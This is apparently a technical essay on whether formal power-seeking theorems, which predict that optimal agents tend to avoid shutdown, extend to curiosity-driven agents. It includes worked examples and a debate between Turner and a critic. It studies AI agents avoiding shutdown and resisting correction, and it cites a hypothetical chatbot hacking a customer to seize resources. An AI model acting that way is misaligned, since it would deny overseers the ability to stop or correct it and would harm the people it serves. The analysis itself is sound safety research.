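Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Let F_a be the options at s that begin with action a, and suppose that F_a contains a copy of F_a′. Then for every γ from 0 to 1:

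- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, action a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′, for most bounded D.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie behind a and a′ only by taking one of these actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then P_D(s, a, γ) ≥ P_D(s, a′, γ) for most D, where P_D is the optimality probability.

Both conditions hold for right and left at Start.

The proof uses φ to pair up reward functions. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 5 at L1, 4 at Off, 3 at R2, 2 at R1 and 0 elsewhere, the best left plan is to stay at L1, which is worth 0.9² × 5/0.1 = 40.5. Going to Off is worth 0.9 × 4/0.1 = 36, and staying at R2 is worth 24.3, so left is optimal. Applying φ makes right optimal, with its best plan worth 40.5. Off is still worth 36, and the left room is worth only about 20.5 because its better state is now L2, where the agent cannot stay.

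The same argument works for any reward r that makes left better than right. Write left(r) and right(r) for the values of the best plans in each room, and φr for the permuted reward. Then

right(φr) ≥ left(r) > right(r) ≥ left(φr).

The first inequality holds because each left plan has a right counterpart that earns the same amount after the swap. The second is the starting assumption. The third holds because swapping twice restores r, so each left plan earns under φr exactly what its right counterpart earns under r. The swap doesn't change the value of Off, so if left was at least as good as Off before the swap, right is at least as good as Off afterwards.

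Every reward that makes left optimal and right not optimal therefore has a partner that does the opposite. Different rewards have different partners, so at least as many rewards favour right as favour left. More can favour right because some rewards that favour right have partners that also favour it. For example, with 5 at R2, 3 at L1 and 0 elsewhere, right is worth 40.5 and left 24.3. After the swap, right is worth 24.3 and left about 21.3.

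### Why the shutdown result needs average reward

Proposition 6.9 does not apply to the comparison between the right room and Off, because the right options do not contain a copy of the Off option. An agent that goes to Off receives Off's reward from the next step onwards, while an agent that goes right must first pass through R0, where it cannot stay. No right plan can therefore spend every step after Start in a single state.

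In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) simplifies the model and concludes that right tends to be optimal over Off at every discount rate. A small count, not taken from any paper, shows that this is wrong for γ strictly between 0 and 1. The count covers the 28 rewards that are 0 at two states and 1 at the other six.

- Off has reward 1 in 21 of them, and going there is then optimal. Right fails to be optimal if R0 has a zero (6 cases) or if R1 and R2 both do (1 case), so Off wins 7 times.
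- Off has reward 0 in the other 7. Right is then optimal unless the second zero is at R0, so right wins 6 times.

The count is 7 to 6 in favour of Off, which is enough to break the "for most" relation. The same count for the left room is 11 to 5 in favour of Off.

Turner and colleagues base their conclusion about shutdown on average reward instead. Average reward per step depends only on where the agent ends up, so the step through R0 no longer matters. Under this criterion, going right beats Off by 7 to 1 in the same orbit.

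Here the theorems use the recurrent state distribution (RSD), which gives the fraction of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. A policy that stays at L1 has an RSD with all its weight on L1, and a policy that alternates between L1 and L2 has an RSD with half its weight on each.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D₁ and D₂, that the agent can reach from s. Suppose that D₁ contains a copy of D₂ and that neither shares any state with the other non-dominated RSDs. Then

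P_D(D₁, average) ≥ P_D(D₂, average) for most D,

where each side is the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in the set. Larger sets of long-run outcomes thus tend to attract average-optimal agents.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x in which the agent can stay for ever. If there is at least one other such state that the agent can reach with certainty, then

P_D(all RSDs except staying at x, average) ≥ P_D(staying at x, average) for most D.

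With a third such state, the reverse relation fails. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so it can avoid staying at Off permanently only by never going there. With independent uniform rewards, direct integration gives probabilities of about 0.47 for ending up in the right room, 0.29 for the left room and 0.24 for Off.

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man with its usual score removed. When a ghost is about to catch the player, moving away leads to thousands of possible long-run outcomes and being eaten leads to one, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid being eaten. This result depends on the final screen, which in the paper preserves the game's final configuration, so different endings are different states. Turner said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that if every game ended on the same screen, average-optimal policies would not necessarily tend to keep the player alive.

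Thorstad uses the same dependence as an objection. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. With enough states, Dreamland contains copies of both rooms' options, so agents tend to enter it, even if all they do there is count sheep. If a sensible agent would value all those states alike, as one might reply, then counting them is little help in predicting what the agent will do. In the theorems, every state could have its own reward, so someone has to decide which differences deserve a separate state.

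An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads towards three possible final states and another towards just two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, POWER is 3/4 after the first action and 2/3 after the second. Yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the extra final state is the best of the three. A result that covers both POWER and optimality without such exceptions requires a fork, where the two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes.

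### Most rewards versus a given reward

Thorstad describes an agent that values Off at 3, L1 and L2 at 2, R1 and R2 at 1, and the remaining states at 0. This agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the values of Off and one of the right-hand states (an involution) would make it go right instead, but Thorstad notes that the agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof". Its choice to shut down is consistent with the theorems.

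Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions, which can cause confusion on this point. The claim is true in that one can form the orbit of a single reward, and the theorem then describes how the members of that orbit are divided between the two actions. To find out which action the original reward favours, one still has to solve the MDP for that reward.

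Turner and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Pathak and co-authors, on curiosity driven by prediction error, as an example of an intrinsic motivation that an observer may be unsure about. But once the observer knows the curiosity formula, the starting records and the environment, the bonus, recast as a fixed reward, is one particular function, and the theorems do not determine which action it makes optimal.

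The theorems are about most rewards in an orbit. Concluding that a particular agent will probably seek power also requires assuming that its reward is typical of its orbit. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that his theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most possible goals conflict with human ones, but the theorems alone do not establish that probability.

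POWER also measures only the agent's own prospects. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### The assumptions

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that power-seeking theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces. Six assumptions matter for curiosity bonuses.

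The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states. Their definition of "most" counts the members of an orbit, and each orbit is finite because a finite list has finitely many permutations. With infinitely many states, both sides of a comparison can be infinite, and "at least as many" has no obvious meaning. Including visit counts in the state creates this problem if the counts can grow without limit.

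The theorems assume that the agent observes the full state. A policy in the paper assigns an action to every state, so the agent must be able to tell states apart. If it couldn't distinguish L1 from R1, it would have to act the same in both, and some of the options in F(s) would be unavailable. Turner and colleagues warn that agents in many real tasks see only part of the state, and that training seldom produces an optimal policy. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but the 2021 paper does not prove this. In the podcast interview, Turner mentions further results that don't require full observability.

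The theorems assume that the reward is a fixed number for each state. A recast curiosity bonus can meet this requirement, though some bonuses need extra records in the state. The proof also requires that any state can receive any number on the list of rewards, including combinations that no curiosity formula would produce.

The theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, so it acts as if it already knew the transition probabilities, whereas a curious agent is often still learning them. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has five final states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error because each requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number.

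With independent uniform rewards and in the limit as γ approaches 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random starts with a POWER of 1/2. Once it has learned how to reach three of the final states, its POWER is 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. Once it can reach all five, its POWER is 5/6. So an agent can gain this kind of power by learning, without any change in the environment. The main theorems do not capture this gain because they assume the agent has full knowledge from the start. Turner's dissertation extends the results to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures, provided they are retargetable.

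The copies must be exact. Suppose an agent trying to stay at L1 slips to L2 once in 10,000 attempts, while staying at R1 always works. No plan in the right room reproduces those slips, so the right options no longer contain a copy of the left ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness "can make it hard to satisfy theorem 6.13's similarity requirement". In the interview, Turner calls the requirement behind Proposition 6.9 "pretty delicate". He suspects, but does not prove, that a weaker conclusion would still hold if one transition probability changed by 0.0001.

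The theorems count every permutation of a reward function equally, so a reward that makes shutdown the best outcome counts as much as one that makes it the worst, however unlikely a designer is to choose either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

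## The case that the theorems carry over

The theorems don't restrict what a state can represent, so "in the hall after two visits to A and one to B" can be a state just as "in the hall" can. An augmented MDP with finitely many states is therefore an MDP of the type Turner and colleagues study, and their proofs apply to it unchanged. If the recast reward gives each augmented state a fixed number, it has an orbit like any other reward function.

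For bonuses paid on transitions, such as learning progress, the state must also store the last bonus. Turner's essay *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* mentions converting an MDP with rewards for actions into one with rewards for states and then applying the results. But the extra states can change the graph's symmetries, so one has to check them after the conversion.

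### From states to lotteries

Turner later argued that the results had never required MDPs. He restated them for an agent that chooses from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes to maximise expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) published a general version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

With d possible outcomes, a lottery x is a list of d probabilities and a utility function u is a list of d numbers. The expected utility is Σ xᵢuᵢ. A visit distribution, rescaled so that its entries add up to 1, can take the place of the lottery, because a policy's value is also a sum of entries times rewards. The proofs rely on this sum staying the same when we swap labels in the same way in both lists. This holds whether the labels stand for rooms, tables of counts or entire histories.

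Let C be the set of all available lotteries, and let A and B be two groups of these lotteries. B contains n copies of A if there are n label swaps that each turn A into part of B and leave the other copies unchanged. If each swap also maps C onto itself, then in every orbit at least n times as many utility functions favour B over A as favour A over B. So B is at least as good as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the utility functions in the orbit. The earlier paper guaranteed this for only half of them and raised the question of whether a million suitable swaps would give a stronger result than one.

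The case where every outcome is certain shows why. Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost has utility 10 in two of the six possible orders and a fruit does in the other four, so survival is optimal in two thirds of the orbit.

When outcomes are certain, the symmetry condition is also easy to satisfy, because any outcome can swap places with any other. When outcomes depend on chance, the condition can fail. For example, if one group contains only even mixes of two outcomes and the other contains only even mixes of three, no relabelling of outcomes turns one group of lotteries into the other.

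The agent no longer has to observe the full state. An outcome can be a complete observation history, and a policy based only on observations still produces a lottery over histories. Curiosity bonuses fit this setup. Over a fixed number of steps, the total of the count bonuses depends only on what the agent observed, so it is an ordinary utility function over observation histories.

The robot provides an example (the calculation is illustrative and not from any paper). It makes four trips from the hall to room A or room B, and we again leave out the hall's own bonus. Now add a switch that works only before the first trip, turns the robot off for good and earns nothing. That gives 17 possible histories:

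| History | Number of histories | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Two visits to each room | 6 | 3.41 |
| Three visits to one room, one to the other | 8 | 3.28 |
| Four visits to the same room | 2 | 2.78 |
| Switched off at the start | 1 | 0 |

The theorem guarantees that staying on is optimal for at least 16/17 of the orbit, but here it is optimal for the whole orbit. In any shuffle of the 17 totals, at most one of the six tied for highest can fall on the switch, so at least five go to histories in which the robot stays on. Staying on is the only optimal choice in 11/17 of the shuffles, and the two choices tie in the rest. The conclusion therefore holds for the actual curiosity bonus as well as its permutations, which the general theorem does not guarantee.

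*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also uses an abstract decision-theoretic framework, but its formalisation is different and its conclusion is more guarded. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that the claim may predict little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing a good deal about its goals.

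### Agents that do not choose optimally

Turner and Tadepalli show that the same counts hold for many decision rules besides optimal choice. One of their examples picks lotteries at random, with exponentially more weight on those with higher expected utility. Another draws a few lotteries at random and takes the best of them. The theorem applies even to an agent that minimises utility, because minimising u is the same as maximising −u, and the same count applies to the orbit of −u.

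They also consider an agent that learns the rewards of five actions by trial and error and then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. For any four of the actions, the reward functions that make the agent more likely to settle on one of those four than on the fifth outnumber those that do the opposite by at least four to one.

These procedures are all retargetable, meaning that permuting the utilities can switch the choice from the smaller group to the larger one. A program that always presses "down" is not retargetable. Neither is DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, when it plays *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards. It explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the rewards elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be easier to retarget, partly because they explore more. If so, a curiosity bonus could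 strengthen the tendency indirectly, by helping the agent discover outcomes that its task reward can then favour.

Turner has since become much more sceptical about the practical value of the optimal-policy results. In a note added in 2023, he describes *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that a reward function usually determines how training updates the network, and is not the trained agent's goal. This is a serious objection to using the theorems to predict what trained systems will do, but it applies equally to fixed task rewards and curiosity bonuses, so it does not count against extending the theorems from one to the other.

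### The pixel-flipping example

Turner's main illustration of the lottery form is an agent that watches a 100 × 100 black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it keeps control for the other 49 steps.

Death leaves one possible observation history, while survival leaves 10,000 choices at each of 49 steps. Every sequence of choices produces a different series of images, so survival allows 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ histories, each of which can swap places with the death history. Therefore, for any utility function over observation histories, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as flipping pixel 1 for at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the utility functions in its orbit.

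The same reasoning applies to a partial loss of control. Suppose flipping pixel 1 limits the agent to two pixels from then on instead of killing it. The agent can still produce 2⁴⁹ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ histories, and the set of histories after flipping pixel 2 contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of this smaller set. Turner gives 10¹⁸², which is slightly too high because he rounds 2⁴⁹ down before dividing by it, but the correction makes no practical difference.

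Turner finds that the tendency is much weaker for rewards on states, using a four-pixel image as an example. For rewards on histories, survival leaves 4⁴⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ observation histories. For rewards on states, he includes the time step and whether the agent is alive in each state, makes the agent stay in its final state forever, and uses average reward, so only the final image matters. He counts 16 final images for a living agent and one for a dead agent, which gives a guaranteed share of 16/17.

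The agent must flip exactly one pixel at each step, so if the image starts blank, the number of black pixels after 50 flips is even. Only 8 of the 16 images satisfy that, so the correct number of final images is 8 and the guaranteed share is 8/9. This strengthens Turner's point, since the share for histories falls short of 1 by only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

The gap comes from how freely utilities can vary across histories. With a reward function on states, a history's value is the discounted sum of its rewards, so two histories that pass through the same states at the same times must have the same value. With average reward, histories that end in the same final state also have the same value. A general utility function over histories can give every history its own value, and the agent stays alive in nearly all of those histories.

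The example also depends on leaving the agent's actions out of the history. A dead agent can still press 49 buttons in many different orders, and if the history records these actions, each order becomes a separate outcome and the advantage of survival disappears.

### Making the process finite

The finite theorems do not cover an augmented state that contains unlimited counts or an ever-growing history. Turner argues that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes anyway. Turner and Tadepalli note that their central counting theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they do not see how to apply it to partially observable processes with infinitely many states. There are several ways to avoid this problem.

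- **A fixed horizon.** If the agent stops after T steps and has finitely many actions and observations, it has finitely many possible histories. The state must show how many steps remain, unless the counts or the history already do. To use the average-reward theorems, one must also specify what happens after the last step, for example by making the agent stay in its final state.
- **Capped counts.** If each counter stops at 3, the robot's building has 40 reachable augmented states: 16 in the hall and 12 in each room. The drawback is that the bonus never falls below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. A cap of 10,000 lowers that floor to 0.01, at the cost of about 100 million pairs of counts for the hall alone. Either way, the reward only approximates the original.
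- **Resets.** Starting the counts afresh in each episode keeps them bounded if episodes have a maximum length. Everything else that affects the bonus must be reset as well. A prediction network that keeps its weights from one episode to the next carries its history with it.
- **Finitely many candidate environments with deterministic responses.** Each observation then either rules out a candidate or is consistent with it, and the remaining candidates keep their relative odds from the prior. The belief depends only on which candidates remain, so K candidates allow at most 2ᴷ − 1 beliefs. For the caterpillar's two possible bushes, that gives the three beliefs found earlier. Noisy responses can shift the odds by a different amount after each new series of observations, which generally allows infinitely many beliefs.

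A neural network on a digital computer has finitely many possible settings (2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ for a million 32-bit weights), so a bonus based on prediction error could satisfy the finiteness assumption without modification. But the resulting graph would be too large to draw, and the theorems still require one part of it to contain a copy of another.

### Checking the augmented graph

The theorems therefore carry over to the augmented process if it is finite, one set of its options contains a copy of another, and the relevant theorem's other conditions hold. The theorem's conclusion then holds for most rewards on the augmented states. The physical graph does not determine whether these conditions are met.

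If the robot's building has an off switch in the hall and there is no limit on trips, Off is the only state on the physical graph where the robot can stay. Corollary 6.14, the result behind the shutdown conclusion, requires at least one other such state, so it does not apply. If the robot instead makes four trips and then stays in its final state, the corollary applies because the robot can end up in several places.

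How many places depends on what the state records. *The More Power At Stake* points out that one option against n gives the same guarantee as two against 2n, so a record that divides every outcome equally changes nothing. Records need not divide outcomes equally. The following count, which is not from any paper, lets the robot press the switch before any of its four trips:

| What the state records | Final states after four trips | Final states after switching off |
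|---|---|---|
| Location and number of trips | 2 | 4 |
| Location and visit counts | 8 | 10 |
| Location and full sequence of rooms | 16 | 15 |

The last column applies if the record survives when the robot switches off. With visit counts, there are then 10 switched-off final states and 8 others, so average-optimal policies tend to use the switch at some point, though seldom before the first trip. If switching off erases the record, all 10 merge into one, and the comparison becomes 8 to 1 in favour of never using the switch, even though the floor plan is the same.

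## The case against transfer: recorded actions, states that never recur and fading bonuses

In the robot's building, the switched-off robot had more final states than the working one because the record survived shutdown. That record stopped growing at shutdown. If button presses are still added to the record after the agent is switched off, even though they have no effect, the tendency to stay on can vanish completely. The average-reward theorems face two further difficulties. No augmented state can occur twice if the record grows at every step, and a bonus that fades has a long-run average of zero whatever the agent does.

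### When the record includes actions

Suppose an agent has two buttons and presses one of them at each of three steps. If it starts with button 1, it switches off and its screen stays blank. If it starts with button 2, it stays on and the screen shows each later press. Switching off allows one observation history, and staying on allows 2 × 2 = 4. If the five histories have five different utilities, each one has the highest utility in a fifth of the orbit, so staying on is optimal in four fifths of it.

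An action-observation history also records presses that have no effect. After switching off, the agent can still press 1-1, 1-2, 2-1 or 2-2, which makes four histories with the same blank screen. Staying on also leads to four histories, so it is optimal in only half of the orbit.

Turner proved that the same thing happens in any deterministic environment with a fixed set of actions. Let there be k actions and T steps, and let a and b be two possible first actions. The sequence of actions fixes everything the agent observes, so exactly kᵀ⁻¹ histories begin with a and the same number begin with b. Let φ swap these two sets of histories one for one and leave all others unchanged. Suppose the best history after a scores higher under a utility function u than the best history after b. Under φu, the best history after b scores higher by the same amount, and applying φ again restores u. φ therefore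 pairs off the members of each orbit that favour a with those that favour b, so the two groups are the same size. In the pixel-flipping example, this lowers the guaranteed share for survival from almost 1 to one half.

Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a typical utility function of this kind would look like random twitching. He also points out that an observation history can easily become an action-observation history, for example if a sensor displays the agent's previous action. A fully observed environment with reversible dynamics has much the same effect, because each sequence of actions leads to a different state.

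Turner expects no interesting tendency to remain in environments with randomness, but he offers no proof and says that whether the theorems apply depends on the details. A small example, not taken from any paper, supports his caution. Suppose an agent has only two steps and, if it is still on, sees a fair coin toss after its second press. Switching off leaves two possible histories, and the agent can choose either with certainty. Staying on leaves four, but the agent can only choose between two 50/50 lotteries, each over two of those histories.

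- If one of the six histories has utility 1 and the rest have 0, staying on wins in 4 cases and switching off in 2.
- If two histories have utility 1, switching off wins in 9 cases and staying on in 6. A switched-off agent can make sure of a 1 if there is one on its side, while a working agent often has only an even chance of getting it.

Randomness therefore breaks the exact balance, but neither choice wins in every orbit.

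These results matter for curiosity because the standard constructions record actions. The history in a BAMDP includes the agent's actions, and so do the histories that Viteri and colleagues use. Off is then no longer a terminal state, because each button leads from Off with history h to Off with a different, longer history. A table that counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state has a similar effect on a smaller scale, since n presses of two buttons can leave n + 1 different tables. A count of visited states avoids this problem, because the count for Off rises by one whichever button the agent presses. A belief also avoids it, provided that useless presses bring no evidence.

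### The dispute over unrolling

Designers can often choose whether the state includes useless actions, so the theorems might depend on an arbitrary choice. Turner's *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021) replies to a critic who posts as ofer. Ofer imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, two different routes can never lead to the same state, so the graph becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. Ofer concluded that all states then have equal POWER.

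That conclusion needs a small correction in a finite tree. With independent uniform rewards, a final state where the agent stays has POWER 1/2, while a state just above two such final states has POWER 2/3. States at the same depth still have equal POWER, which is enough for ofer's point because all the actions available in a state lead to states at the same depth.

Turner writes that he once accepted the criticism but now thinks it is wrong. A policy receives the state in one encoding, such as a game screen, and outputs actions in another. Once developers fix both encodings, the dynamics of the task determine the MDP. He imagines someone claiming that Pac-Man's game-over screen is actually 5 googolplex different terminal states, so that most reward functions would favour dying at once. In *MDPs are not subjective*, the version of the essay on his own site, he calls this a falsifiable but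 false claim about the encoding. The claim would also imply that designers could, in theory, write reward functions that distinguish all those states.

A commenter, Adam, replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. For example, Pac-Man could be encoded with just three states: the start, the ghost and living happily ever after. Moving away from the ghost would then not be power-seeking. Turner answered that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To predict how real agents behave, one can consider the encodings that developers might supply, assign a distribution of reward functions to each, and apply the theorems.

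This criterion gives fairly clear answers for curious agents. SOFE supplies the policy with its count table, so the counts belong in the state. If a policy network receives only the current observation and a separate network computes its bonus, its encoding is the physical state. The augmented process describes that agent's reward correctly, but the policy doesn't receive the augmented state. Language models are a harder case. In the count-based method of Zhang and colleagues, the state is the text generated so far. The model's actions are the pieces of text it adds, so the state is itself a log of actions. The log stops when the model ends its answer, so ending early leaves one history rather than many.

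Ofer accepted that in many problems an agent can lose its influence, and that the graph is then not a regular tree. But he gave the example of a chatbot whose state includes messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser window. He and Turner agreed that POWER is constant in that case. Turner did not see this as a problem, because the customer cannot limit the text the chatbot can produce, so most goals give it no reason to prefer one text over another. Ofer had a particular goal in mind, the amount the customer pays, and argued that a sufficiently capable chatbot might pursue it by hacking the customer and seizing resources.

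He then generalized the objection. Adding an action logger, which records every action but influences nothing, turns any environment's graph into a regular tree. In ofer's view, it would make no sense if such a device could stop the instrumental convergence thesis from applying.

Turner replies by distinguishing two sets of reward functions. If the reward functions of the original environment are carried over unchanged, they ignore the log, and the agent avoids shutdown exactly as often as it did without the log. In the three-step example, the four switched-off histories would have to share one utility, which restores the original result of four fifths. If the reward functions can also depend on the contents of the log, most of them no longer tend to favour avoiding shutdown. Turner accepts that consequence, since a reward function that can depend on the log can easily favour any sequence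 of actions.

Ofer asked why a log should be special when a security camera in the robot's room also records its actions. Turner answered that the logger, by assumption, keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion destroys the robot, whereas a destroyed robot can no longer affect what the camera films. Ofer responded that the robot's moving parts could instead be shut in a box, where they would still move but affect nothing outside. He also argued that sufficiently complex environments may implicitly contain an action log, because one could work out the agent's past actions from the present state. Turner found the camera example interesting but left the discussion without resolving the question.

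A curious agent keeps its record in its own memory, so the answer depends on how it is shut down. Cutting the power normally stops the record, so the agent resembles the robot in front of the camera. If its motors are disconnected but its computer keeps running, it is more like ofer's box, because the program can still choose actions and record them.

### States that never come back

A full history gets longer at every step, so no history state can occur twice. Uncapped visit counts also prevent states from recurring. The robot returns to the hall after every trip, but each trip raises one of its counts, so it returns at most once with counts of three for A and two for B.

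Theorem 6.13 compares recurrent state distributions. Turner and colleagues define these by multiplying the visit distribution by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1. Their setting has finitely many states, so some states must recur. The following derivation, which is not from the paper, applies the definition to a setting where no state recurs.

If an agent visits each state at most once, a state reached at step t gets at most γᵗ discounted visits, which is never more than 1. After multiplication by 1 − γ, no state has a weight above 1 − γ, which is 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. The weights still add up to 1, but as γ approaches 1 they spread over more and more states, and in the limit every weight is zero. Every policy then has the same list of zeros, which is not a distribution and gives wrong averages. If every state has a reward of 1, the average reward is 1, but weighting the rewards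 by zeros gives 0.

Theorem 6.13 then has no cycles to compare. Corollary 6.14 needs at least two states in which the agent can stay for ever, and a working agent with a growing record has none. If the record stops at shutdown, the robot can stay in Off with any pair of counts it has reached, so the only cycles are states in which it is switched off. A method that compares cycles would therefore leave out every future in which the robot keeps working.

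Proposition 6.9 transfers better because it uses visit distributions at a given discount rate and needs no cycles. Its side condition for the POWER result holds automatically, since the agent can never return to the state where it made its choice. If the history includes actions, the side condition for the optimality result also holds, because different choices lead to separate branches of the tree. The proposition still requires one part of the process to contain a copy of another.

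The definition of "most" causes more trouble. Suppose one branch has ten times as many states as another at every depth, and consider the reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. Infinitely many of these functions favour each branch, and the two groups pair off exactly, so each group has "at least as many" functions as the other.

For independent rewards, the counting can be avoided with a short, unpublished extension of the published proof. The extension assumes that there are finitely many actions and that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bounded distribution, so a best plan exists for every γ below 1. The swap φ pairs each reward function that makes only the smaller branch optimal with one that makes only the larger branch optimal. Because φ leaves the joint distribution of rewards unchanged, the partners together are exactly as probable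 as the originals. The action that leads to the larger branch is therefore at least as likely to be optimal, even with infinitely many states.

Turner's version for lotteries also assumes finite sets. In a footnote he writes that he doesn't think this assumption is necessary, but that the mathematics gets much messier without it. One reason is that it is unclear how to define the non-dominated members of an infinite set, so a few key results break.

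Suppose an agent can choose lotteries that give outcome x with probability 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and otherwise give y. If it prefers y, the first lottery is strictly best. If it prefers x, every lottery is worse than the next one, so none is best. The finite definition keeps only options that are strictly best for some utility function, so it would keep the first lottery and discard all the others, even though an agent who prefers x would rather have any of them than the first.

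### Bonuses that average to zero

Suppose the world has n states and the agent receives 1/√N on each visit. The first m visits to a state bring 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√m, which is at most 2√m. Over T steps, the sum of the square roots of all the visit counts is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and it is then √(nT). So

average bonus per step ≤ 2√(nT)/T = 2√(n/T),

which approaches zero as T grows, whatever policy the agent follows.

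For example, let an agent move freely between three rooms or stay where it is:

| Steps | Total, visits spread evenly | Total, one room only | Average, spread evenly | Average, one room only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 342 | 199 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,460 | 1,999 | 0.0035 | 0.0020 |

The agent that spreads its visits collects about 73% more in both rows, but both agents' average rewards go to zero, so both policies are optimal under the average-reward criterion. If a switched-off agent earns no bonus, its average is also zero, so switching off at the first step is optimal too.

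In their October 2026 paper, Viteri and colleagues prove this tie for an environment with four possible observations. Over H steps, every policy's total lies between √H and 4√H. As H grows, every policy's total goes to infinity and its average per step goes to zero, so neither limit can rank policies. A finite horizon can rank them, but it doesn't favour the better explorers. With 64 or more steps, every policy that earns the highest total skips an opening action that would have answered a question about the environment.

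Policies also tie on long-run average information gain, for a simpler reason. The expected gain equals the expected fall in entropy, and entropy cannot fall below zero, so the expected total cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's initial belief. With 1,000 equally likely environments, the limit is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Over a million steps, that averages at most about 0.00001 bits per step, and the average approaches zero under every policy as the number of steps grows.

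The undiscounted total can sometimes still distinguish between policies. For the coin under the cup, looking earns 1 bit and never looking earns none. But Viteri and colleagues also give an example in which every policy's expected total is exactly 2 bits.

This does not make Theorem 6.13 false for a fading bonus on a finite augmented process. A reward function that makes every average the same favours neither set of outcomes, so it counts for neither side of the comparison. The theorem can still be true of other rewards in the orbit, but average optimality gives this particular agent no reason to avoid shutdown.

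Some curiosity bonuses do not fade. An agent that receives −log₂ of the probability it gave to each observation still earns 1 bit from every toss of a coin it knows is fair. If it keeps watching coin tosses, its average reward stays positive, so its policies can be ranked by average reward.

Letting γ approach 1 is different from maximising average reward. Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of the optimal policies at lower discount rates, and they prove that this limit exists in finite MDPs. For the coin under the cup, looking immediately is the only optimal plan at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and also in the limit. Its average reward is no higher than that of looking later or never looking.

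The robot with two rooms behaves the same way. Entering the room with fewer visits collects the available bonuses in descending order, so it is optimal at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Viteri and colleagues likewise find that every discount rate below 1 distinguishes the policies in their 2-bit example, although the undiscounted total does not.

In a finite MDP, any policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1 is also average-optimal. When every policy is average-optimal, this fact does not help identify which ones stay optimal. Theorem 6.13 therefore cannot be used as a result about high discount rates, and Turner and colleagues leave the connection between the two to future work. Proposition 6.9 covers the limit directly, but it does not apply to every comparison with shutdown.

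With infinitely many states, optimal policies can converge to a poor policy as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Suppose an agent can stop after any number n of observations and then receives a single reward of 1 − 1/n, discounted by γⁿ. The best time to stop is after 10 or 11 observations at γ = 0.99, and after 100 or 101 at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the best stopping time grows without limit, so the optimal policies converge to one that never stops and earns nothing.

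### What the finite repairs fix

The repairs that make an augmented process finite do not all meet these objections.

| Repair | Useless actions on record | No state recurs | Averages tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | No help | Works | Works if the final state keeps paying the total |
| Capped counts | Works if only states are counted | Works | Policies tie at the floor instead |
| Resets between episodes | No help | Works | Works |
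| Finitely many beliefs | Works | Works | Depends on how the bonus is written |

A fixed horizon cannot answer the objection about recorded actions, because Turner's proof already assumes one. Resets do not help either, because a switched-off agent could repeat any sequence of useless button presses in every episode, and each sequence would form a separate cycle. Capped counts avoid the problem if they count only states. If they count each action in each state, a switched-off agent with two buttons and a cap of 3 can settle permanently on any of seven count tables.

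A more direct remedy is to stop recording the history at shutdown. Shutdown then leads to only one history again, however many buttons the agent might have pressed afterwards. A BAMDP by definition adds every step to the history, so stopping the record requires an extra rule. That rule is reasonable when shutdown stops the program, but not when it only disconnects the motors.

All four repairs allow states to recur. With a fixed horizon, the agent stays in its final state. Capped counts eventually stop rising, and resets return the agent to earlier states. Once a belief has ruled out everything it can, it stops changing, so the agent can return to the same physical state with the same belief.

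The tie between policies' average rewards is harder to remove. With capped counts, every state eventually gives the same minimum bonus, so all policies that keep receiving it have the same average. If a switched-off agent receives nothing, the cap makes staying on better than shutdown, but the agent still has no reason to visit one room rather than another.

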